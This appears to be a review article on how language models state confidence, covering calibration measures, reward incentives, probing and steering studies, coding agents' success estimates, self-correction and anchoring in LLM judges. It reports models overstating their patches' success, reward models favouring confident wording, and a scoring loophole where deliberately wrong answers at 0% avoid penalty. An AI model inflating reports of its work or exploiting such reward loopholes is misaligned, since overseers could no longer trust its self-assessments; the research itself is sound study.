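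The paper describes these figures as covering all four options, but they fit the chosen answers better. Gemma 3 4B got 58.1% right in the chat format. If it had been certain of every answer, its ECE would have been .419 on the chosen answers, almost exactly the published .421, and about .21 over all four options. So post-training seems to have left this model nearly certain of every answer it chose.

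Whether post-training also damaged discrimination is unclear, because the study reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC.

Post-training can't be the whole cause, because base models are also bad at stating their confidence as a percentage. A base model continues text, so it can answer if the prompt ends where the percentage should go. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage on each of the four options, the average ECE was .39 for base models and .61 for chatbots. They cite a suggestion by Xiong and colleagues (2024) that models imitate how people express certainty. People probably seldom write down an answer and add that they are 30% sure of it.

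### What the training rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people cannot compare every pair of replies, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences and score the chatbot's replies during training. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not those replies are correct.

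Suppose a reward model gives 1 for a right answer and adds 0.2 times the stated confidence. On a question where the chatbot has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.50. Stating higher confidence always earns more because the reward has no penalty for overconfidence.

Another explanation they cite, from Xiao and colleagues (2025), is that training on preferences can concentrate nearly all the token probability on the preferred reply, so the model stops giving weight to alternatives that may be correct. This would explain Gemma's near-certainty in the table better than it explains a written "95%".

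Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame training that favours giving an answer, even a wrong one, over "I don't know". School exams create the same incentive when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, because even a student with a 10% chance of being right should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the student should guess only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

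This explains why models guess, but not why they are so confident in their guesses. A test that counts only right answers gives a guess the same score whether the model states 10% or 95% confidence. Because such a test doesn't penalise high confidence, any preference for confident wording in another part of the training can raise the confidence a model states.

### A reward for honest confidence

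One remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated number. The squared error used in the Brier score works well for this. Let *p* be the model's real chance of being right and *c* the confidence it states. The average penalty is:

*p* × (1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*) × *c*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the model states. The second is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so an honest report always scores highest. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

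Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. For example, training would teach overconfidence if the penalty were the unsquared distance between the confidence and the outcome. A model that is right 70% of the time would then receive an average penalty of .42 if it stated 70%, but only .30 if it stated 100%.

The squared penalty has a loophole of its own. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and pay nothing, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success costs .21. To close the loophole, the developer can add a point for a right answer:

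average reward = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

Stating the honest number is still best, and a model that does so earns *p*², so it also gains by getting more answers right.

Such a reward increases with both discrimination and calibration, but not equally. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 50% chance on another. If it states 95% confidence for both, its average reward is .43. Stating 70% for both raises this to .49, and stating 90% and 50% raises it to .53. More than half of the available gain comes from lowering both numbers by the same amount, which is probably also easier to learn than telling the two questions apart. A trained model could therefore have a much lower ECE without being much better at identifying its mistakes.

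*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites two attempts at this kind of training. Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with proper scoring rules, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. The calculation shows what the reward encourages, but not how much a model learns from it or whether that learning transfers to other kinds of questions.

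### Training a model on its own record

A developer can also fine-tune a model on examples of the confidence it should have stated. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

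Before training, Gemma gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers on a separate set of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% right, with an AUROC of .554. Cacioli had preregistered the plan, including a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The training failed, lowering AUROC to .509 and accuracy to 49.6%.

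The filtering rule had removed almost every example of low confidence. Gemma tends to get a trivia question right every time or wrong every time, so most of the 1,107 questions that passed had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write 95%.

In a second attempt, which was not preregistered, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and its AUROC on questions it had not seen rose to .774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order reached only .501, so the improvement came from matching the targets to the right questions.

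The trained model outputs only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%, each about half the time. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. This poor calibration is easy to fix by replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77%. The drop in accuracy, to 49.7%, is more serious. Wrong answers in the training set do not seem to be the cause, because accuracy fell just as much when the filter had removed them.

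Cacioli describes the result as compressing a ten-answer signal, which has an AUROC of .999, into a single number. That signal is the number of correct answers among the ten, so computing it requires the answer key. A developer without a key can only count how often the answers agree. In Meyer and colleagues' test of newer models, agreement with three further attempts had an AUROC of .77 for DeepSeek Flash and .79 for Claude Sonnet 5, well below the AUROC of the models' stated confidence.

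On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from .535 to .616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to believe because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 58% for the same model. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them, so this gain needs replication. The study covers one small model.

### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

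The remedies so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Miao and Ungar studied the internal workings of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model produces a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations, with the weights chosen to predict something of interest.

Each model answered the same questions 50 times, and one probe was trained to predict the share of right answers. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of being right. Both probes worked on new questions. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the best confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

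A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below .04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the accuracy and confidence directions have about as little in common as unrelated ones.

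Different weights can sometimes extract the same information, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. They conclude that the model has the information needed for accurate confidence but does not use it when writing the number.

The result depends on how the directions are computed, though. A second method subtracts the average activations for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, then does the same for accuracy. For the same model, the cosine between the resulting confidence and accuracy directions reached +.26 when the model had only to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

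Miao and Ungar call this drop reasoning contamination because they think solving the problem disrupts the rating. Their set-up makes this doubtful. The combined prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution second, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could affect the rating. The request to solve the problem seems to be enough to change how the two directions relate.

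### Steering the number

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether models use the confidence direction, Miao and Ungar added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing its rating, a technique called steering. Mistral 7B's average confidence on maths problems fell from 64.7% without steering to 23.1% when they subtracted three quarters of a unit, and rose to 99.0% when they added the same amount. Directions from base models also steered the tuned versions, so post-training had not erased them.

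They then used the accuracy probe to choose the amount of steering for each question. If the probe predicted 30%, they steered the model until it stated about 30%. These are the results on maths problems, in percentage points:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average error per question before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
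| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The last two columns compare the stated confidence on each question with the share of 50 attempts that were right. The study does not report AUROC for the steered numbers, but they probably discriminate between right and wrong answers, because the accuracy probe has information about which questions a model will get wrong.

All of that information comes from the probe, however, so a developer who has trained it could skip the steering and show users the probe's estimate. The probe also makes its estimate before the model answers, so it predicts how often the model will get a question right, not whether a particular answer is correct. The steering procedure also takes a lot of compute, since each final rating was an average of 50 steered replies.

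### Tracing the inflated number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. Each layer in these models has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

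Zhao and colleagues took answers that were wrong but confident, replaced each with the right answer in the model's own turn, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for high confidence scores over low ones. In many cases the model became much less confident, although the answer was now correct. They used these cases to trace which parts of the network accounted for the change in confidence.

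Removing the 3,000 most important connections between model parts, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important parts were mainly MLP blocks in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same for different sets of questions.

A control experiment shows what these parts respond to. For Qwen, replacing the wrong answer with the truth lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 units. Replacing it with another plausible but wrong answer lowered it by 7.7, and replacing it with something unrelated lowered it by 8.7. In one example the question was a man's occupation, the model's answer was "architect", and the three replacements were "politician", "priest" and "board game". These parts therefore do not detect whether an answer is true. They raise confidence when the answer is the one the model itself gave. (Zhao and colleagues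 chose the cases in which the truth lowered confidence, so the effect is smaller or absent in others.)

To reduce the inflation, they subtracted a multiple of the overconfidence direction in the ten most important parts. The table compares the best result with Platt scaling, an older method that leaves the model alone and fits a curve to convert its stated confidence into the share of answers that are right:

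| Model and questions | ECE before | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rare facts (PopQA) | .568 | .020 | .008 |
| Llama, MMLU | .176 | .074 | .026 |
| Llama, search queries (NQOpen) | .507 | .088 | .036 |
| Qwen, search queries (NQOpen) | .555 | .103 | .016 |

Platt scaling did better than steering every time, even though the steering column shows results for whichever strength worked best on the test questions. Zhao and colleagues say they aimed to understand the mechanism rather than beat existing methods. Platt scaling needs marked answers, but so does choosing the steering strength.

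Steering may even have made discrimination worse. On the rare facts, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered Llama's ECE from .063 to .020 but worsened its Brier score from .146 to .161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so accuracy did not change. The most likely explanation is that the stronger steering pushed confidence in right and wrong answers towards the same low number. Platt scaling normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it neither improves nor harms discrimination.

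### Does a model that states 95% believe it?

People sometimes take a model's stated confidence as a report of what it believes. If so, a model that writes "95%" when it is right less often reports its actual estimate of its own ability, but that estimate is too high. The number may instead be closer to a manner of speaking, learned from confident text and confident replies.

For small models, the evidence favours the second view. Their activations contain a fairly good estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence is only weakly related to it. Steering moves that stated confidence from 23% to 99% on the same problems. Personas also affect stated confidence. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet play people of different sexes, races and ages, the models stated less confidence as a woman than as a man, while their accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's stated confidence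 hardly varied with these roles.

The probe experiment does not establish that the model knows it is probably wrong. The researchers trained the accuracy probe on the model's results, so the probe may have learned some links between activations and errors that the model does not represent. For example, if the activations encode that a question is about geometry and the model usually fails at geometry, the probe can learn to predict failure even if the model has not inferred this.

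There is also evidence that stated confidence is more than a habit of speech. Cacioli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which models computed a confidence while writing the answer, stored it next to the answer and retrieved it when asked. This stored confidence contained information that token probabilities did not. The newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested also stated confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones very well, which would be hard to explain by habit alone.

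Even those models state different confidence depending on how they are asked. DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time, and the confidence it stated along with its answers averaged close to that. When a second request asked how likely the same answers were to be right, its average was 78%. Rewording the second request, or asking for the chance of being wrong instead, moved 4% to 9% of the two models' answers across an 80% confidence threshold. A school that sends answers below 80% to a teacher would therefore send a different set depending on the wording.

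A stated confidence of "95%" is therefore best treated as a measurement that has to be checked for each model and wording. These studies of model internals used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether large models also have separate estimates of accuracy and confidence.

### Asking before the answer

Most developers can't edit a model's activations, but they can change the prompt. Xu and colleagues proposed answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE), which asks for the model's confidence and its answers in separate prompts. The first prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly. The second shows the same questions and asks only for the answers.

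They used science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE over nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points:

| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Several guesses with a probability for each | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Ten answers, then an estimated total | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
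| AFCE | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

(These are averages of the published results for each combination. The paper's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to have swapped places, so the 58% reduction it reports for GPT-4o is really Claude's, and GPT-4o's is 43%.)

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows. In both, the model gives one estimate per ten questions, and the rows differ in whether it also answers the questions in the same request. Answering first made every model's estimate worse, and Claude's much worse. Most of the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested likewise gave higher estimates after a test than before it.

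Part of the improvement comes simply from lower stated confidence. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, AFCE raised ECE from 1.4 to 17.1 for Llama and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude, taking both from nearly perfect calibration to clear underconfidence. Xu and colleagues found that these two models' confidence varied little with difficulty. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely with AFCE, so for that model the method improved discrimination between easy and hard question sets.

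AFCE cannot help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones within a set. With an estimate of six correct answers out of ten, a teacher still doesn't know which four to check. AFCE is better suited to deciding whether to give a model a batch of work at all.

The results also hold for questions without answer options, though the evidence is thin. On 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o was right about a third of the time. Its confidence averaged 87% when it gave its answer and rating together, and 25% with AFCE. The published ECE for AFCE is 6 points, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 11 points (25% against 36%). At least one of these figures must be wrong, though the improvement is still very large.

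Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes over the model's processing, so the model falls back on a standard level of confidence, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. AFCE doesn't remove the influence of personas, which still appeared in experiments that used it.

### Showing the model alternatives

The second row of the table shows top-k prompting, in which the model lists its best few guesses and gives a probability for each. This is meant to reduce overconfidence by making the model divide 100% among several answers. It helped Llama and Claude a great deal but GPT-4o very little. On expert physics, GPT-4o's ECE was 43.4 with the ordinary prompt and 44.3 with top-k prompting.

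Cacioli cites a related method by Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in which the model invents plausible wrong answers, called distractors, that help calibrate its confidence. Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest why this could work. When a model rates each option separately, its confidences add up to far more than 100%, and a developer can correct for that by dividing each one by their total.

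Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its answer and, when asked separately about two distractors, gives them 80% and 70%. The answer's share of the total is 90 / 240, or 38%. On another question, the model again gives its answer 90% but gives the distractors 10% and 0%, so the answer's share is 90%. Including the distractors distinguishes two answers that had the same stated confidence.

This is an advantage over methods that lower every number by a similar amount. But it improves discrimination in practice only if a model accepts distractors more readily when its own answer is wrong, and a model with a firm misconception may reject them all. Xu and colleagues report only ECE for the top-k method, so their results don't show whether discrimination improves.

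### Asking about effort instead

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask about. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) took six other questions from psychological research on how people appraise situations. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, did 38 tasks in eight areas such as coding, maths and science. After each task, they rated the effort they had needed, their understanding, their ability and their self-esteem from 1 to 10, along with how pleasant the task was and how relevant it was to their goals. They rated their confidence last so that it would not influence the other ratings.

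Effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Replacing confidence with the best single rating for each model raised AUROC by these averages, in percentage points:

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open models | 8.4 | 8.9 |

These figures somewhat overstate the gains. Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results, and because confidence was one of the candidates, the gain could never be negative. But each model did roughly 3,000 tasks at each level, so lucky picks should account for only a small part of gains this size. The ratings about feelings, such as pleasantness, added very little on their own.

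The figures also pool very different tasks. A model that reports high effort on every maths problem and low effort on every vocabulary question will get a good AUROC if it makes more mistakes in maths, even if its effort ratings don't separate its right maths answers from its wrong ones. Effort was still most often the best predictor when the researchers looked at each area separately, so pooling probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. Effort did best on tasks that require reasoning, while ability and confidence did best on recalling facts.

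A model's effort rating may not describe anything that happened inside it, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether it does. One possible reason for its success is that training has put less pressure on it than on stated confidence. People like a confident reply but have little reason to prefer one that claims to have taken no effort. The study did not test this explanation.

This method has the best evidence of improved discrimination among the prompting methods here. In the same study, effort and ability ratings did about as well as more elaborate ways of asking for confidence, including top-k prompting. The ratings are not probabilities, though, so a school would need marked essays to find out how often the model is right when it reports an effort of 7.

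A developer who has graded work can also train a small program to combine all seven ratings. The best such program raised AUROC on hard tasks by 11 points for closed models and 17 for open ones, compared with using confidence alone. Averaging the ratings instead gave worse predictions than confidence alone.

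## Acting on a model's evaluation of its own work

Developers act on a model's evaluation of its own work in three main ways. They accept the work it rates highly and send the rest to a person, they have the model revise its answers, or they train it on its own ratings. Deciding which work to accept requires ratings that separate good work from bad. Revision requires the model to find its mistakes without changing too many correct answers. Training is the most demanding use because it changes the model that produces the next ratings, so an error in the ratings can reinforce itself.

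### Accepting work above a threshold

Suppose a software team has a model write 100 patches (a patch is a proposed change to a program), of which 30 are correct. The model rates the chance that each patch is correct. The team accepts every patch with a rating of 70% or more and has a programmer check the others. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| | Rating of 70% or more | Rating below 70% |
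|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong patches | 43 | 27 |

Of the 68 accepted patches, 25 (37%) are correct, which is hardly better than the 30% the team would get by accepting every patch.

The ratings are overconfident, so the team might rescale them with a method such as Platt scaling, which might turn a rating of 70% into 30%. The patches stay in the same order, so if the team also lowers its threshold from 70% to 30%, it accepts the same 68 patches. Another threshold would select a different group, but the team could have selected that group with the old ratings too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) points out that such a rescaling affects only where the threshold should go.

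Rescaling is still useful, because the team needs realistic numbers to decide where to put the threshold. If *p* is the chance that a patch is correct, accepting it pays on average when:

*p* × benefit of a correct patch > (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong one

If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a patch is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50%. Accepting all 68 patches, of which 25 are correct and 43 are wrong, then leaves the team worse off by the value of 18 correct patches. Calibrated ratings would average 37% for this group, and the team would know to accept few or none of the patches.

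To do better than that, the team needs ratings that more reliably rank correct patches above wrong ones. If it accepted the 25 correct patches and only 15 wrong ones, 62.5% of the accepted patches would be right, and the team would gain the value of 10 patches. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the same argument about classifiers that can decline difficult cases.

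Some calibration methods change the order. If patches rated 90% are right less often than patches rated 70%, the team can rank the 70% group higher. Doing this reliably takes many patches already marked right or wrong, and the same paper cites evidence that one such method, histogram binning, consistently made discrimination worse.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

If the team knew only whether each patch was rated above or below 70%, the AUROC in this example would be .61. Real ratings can be worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models as coding agents, which work through a task in many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average programming task requires changes to 107 lines in four files.

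A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the program and its history but couldn't change or run anything. Kaddour and colleagues asked for the estimate before the work began, at three points along the way and after the patch was complete. They also tried a version of the last request that told the agent to look for bugs first. The table gives average estimates with the AUROC in brackets. (Some averages are the published overconfidence added to the success rate.)

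| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% (.62) | 99% (.53) | 64% (.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (.53) | 87% (.49) | 58% (.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (.51) | 80% (.64) | 37% (.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (.53) | 67% (.64) | 17% (.52) |
| After | 73% (.58) | 77% (.51) | 61% (.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (.55) | 62% (.57) | 47% (.64) |

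When evaluating a finished patch, the models predicted 61% to 77% success, but actual success was 22% to 35%. A patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, which sometimes reject good work. However, the tests would have to wrongly reject at least a third of all patches to explain gaps this large.

The estimates had little value for choosing between patches either. Predicting each model's actual success rate on every task would give a Brier score of .23 for GPT, .17 for Gemini and .20 for Claude. The best scores in the study were .31, .51 and .26, so this constant prediction would have been more accurate than any of these methods.

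For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than estimates made after it, although the later estimates used more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the agent's confidence. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. It first estimated a 45% chance of success, because it might not find the exact name the browser's engine uses for the setting. After reading a tidy patch, the agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

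The evidence that estimates made before the work are generally better than those made after it is weak. The 95% intervals for GPT's AUROC run from .50 to .75 before the work and from .46 to .70 after it, and Claude's are just as wide. None of the differences is statistically significant. If chance alone decided which estimate had the higher AUROC, it would be the earlier one for all three models one time in eight.

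The models' confidence estimates fell as the work progressed, for 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, by 46 points compared with 38, so stopping the attempts with the largest falls would have been a mistake.

The raters could not run the programs. An agent that writes and runs its own tests has evidence that does not depend on how plausible the patch looks, so its estimates may be much better. The three companies have also since released newer models.

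### Looking for bugs

Telling the agent to look for problems lowered its estimates and improved calibration for every model. Expected calibration error fell from .42 to .30 for GPT, from .66 to .53 for Gemini and from .37 to .24 for Claude. The cost per patch more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52, because the agent took more steps.

Kaddour and colleagues then checked whether the new prompt lowered estimates more for wrong patches than for correct ones. GPT's estimates dropped by nearly the same amount for both, 12 points for wrong patches and 11 for correct ones, so the prompt did little more than subtract a constant. Applying Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates reduced GPT's ECE to .01. But GPT's ratings discriminate so poorly between correct and wrong patches that a team using them would still not know which to accept.

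The other two models show some sign of real improvement. Gemini's estimates dropped by 18 points for wrong patches and 5 for correct ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. In one case, a patch that failed was meant to add a field to a website's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw that the patch added the field to a list and gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. But even for Gemini and Claude, the observed difference between correct and wrong patches could be due to chance.

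A team that needs discrimination can reject the best method if it chooses by calibration. Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of each patch's two ordinary estimates, one made before the work and one after. This gave the worst ECE in the study for every model, but the best AUROC for GPT and Claude (.68 and .65). With 100 tasks and several methods to choose from, that lead in AUROC may be due to chance.

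Self-preference cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence, because GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own. They rated each other's patches on 25 of the tasks. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues count as self-preference. Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. A simpler reading is that both models preferred GPT's patches, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT did solve more of the full set of tasks, so much of that preference may be deserved.

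### Deciding whether to attempt a task

A confidence threshold can also decide which jobs a model takes on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. It saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which gives:

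average profit per offer = ½ × (share of feasible tasks accepted − share of infeasible tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, while one that accepts only the contracts it can complete earns 50 cents per offer. All the models expected to succeed more than half the time, even after a run of failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

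This follows from the formula, though it may look like a contradiction. A model that accepts 90% of the feasible tasks and 85% of the infeasible ones earns 2.5 cents per offer. With the same ranking of tasks and a stricter threshold, it might accept 60% of the feasible tasks and 40% of the infeasible ones, which earns 10 cents. Better calibration can therefore raise profit when the threshold is wrong, but once the threshold is right, only better discrimination can raise it further.

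The models' choices were close to what their stated confidence would justify, given some risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models report their confidence reliably. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model could see its stated confidence when it decided and may just have acted consistently with it.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, and state their confidence after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend, possibly because they asked a separate agent to assess the work. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, so ownership bias could have raised the later estimates. This explanation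 is a guess, because the tasks and most of the models also differed.

### Revising an answer

Asking a model to check and revise its answer can make it less accurate. Suppose a share *a* of its first answers is right. On revision, the model fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones:

accuracy after revision = *a* − *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Revision helps only if *f* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *f* is the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and *s* is the share of its right answers that it spoils. A model that spoils a tenth of its right answers has to fix more than 23% of its mistakes to gain anything if it starts at 70% accuracy, and more than 90% of them if it starts at 90%. A more accurate model therefore has to recognise its right answers more reliably for revision to help.

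*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models at the time had trouble correcting their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. A model may fail in this way because it doesn't know enough to spot the mistake, or because it misses a mistake in its own work that it could spot elsewhere.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same wrong answer or faulty solution either in the user's turn or in the model's own. There were three sets of questions: trivial ones, school maths problems in which another model had planted an error, and maths solutions with errors that models had really made. Tsui's measure is:

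blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 30% of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

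These models evidently had the knowledge to fix many errors that they left alone in their own turn. But a model has to write a new reply to an error in the user's turn, whereas after an error in its own turn it continues a reply that may already look complete, and often it just stops. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the error being the model's own.

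Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Across the three sets, accuracy after errors in the model's own turn rose from 57% to 90% for DeepSeek-V3 and from under 5% to 79% for Qwen3 32B without its reasoning mode. "Wait" adds no information about the problem, so these models must already have been able to correct the errors.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. In ordinary collections of example replies, at least half the replies contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these longer examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

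Planted errors exaggerate the problem, because a model would seldom make most of them itself. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and some of those catches may come from having a second attempt with a different prompt. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to see the mistakes, and moving an answer to another turn doesn't supply that knowledge.

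The benchmark also doesn't show how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, because every item contains an error. A developer who adds "Wait" to every reply needs to know that rate as well as how often the model corrects its mistakes. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma gave up correct answers far too readily when an adviser disagreed, so a prompt that makes a model more critical could easily lose more right answers than it gains.

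### When the judge can see an earlier score

A model that revises its work in several rounds often receives the previous round's score along with the new draft. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tests whether an earlier score has this effect on LLM judges.

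They had eight models score 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The scale ran from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another added that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and an earlier score that the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. The text itself never changed. The table shows the effect of the additions, averaged over thousands of calls for each model:

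| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

All the scores fell, and for every judge but the last, the fall was too consistent across the texts to be due to chance. The two increases in the pass rate could be due to chance. For Claude, the effect was large enough to fail more than a fifth of the texts that would otherwise have been judged on their merits.

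It is less clear whether the number itself pulls the new score towards it. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so a judge may have reacted to the earlier failure instead. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The probabilities of its possible scores were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which is consistent with anchoring. Tests with high earlier scores, or with an irrelevant number in the same place, would help separate the two explanations.

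A judge has some reason to take a credible earlier marker's opinion into account, but a developer who asks for a new score usually wants a fresh assessment. If each score depends on the last, ten rounds of scoring provide much less information than ten independent assessments, and a text that starts with an unluckily low score may never pass.

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the messaging company Infobip, also tested the effect on real decisions. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had sorted 441 messages into three classes according to whether they complied with a campaign's rules, and staff had labelled the same messages by hand. GPT-4.1 then classified them again. Of the 222 messages Llama had misclassified, GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% correctly when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when it saw Llama's wrong label. Of the 219 Llama had classified correctly, GPT-4.1 classified 76.3% correctly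 with no label and 68.5% when the researchers showed it a false one.

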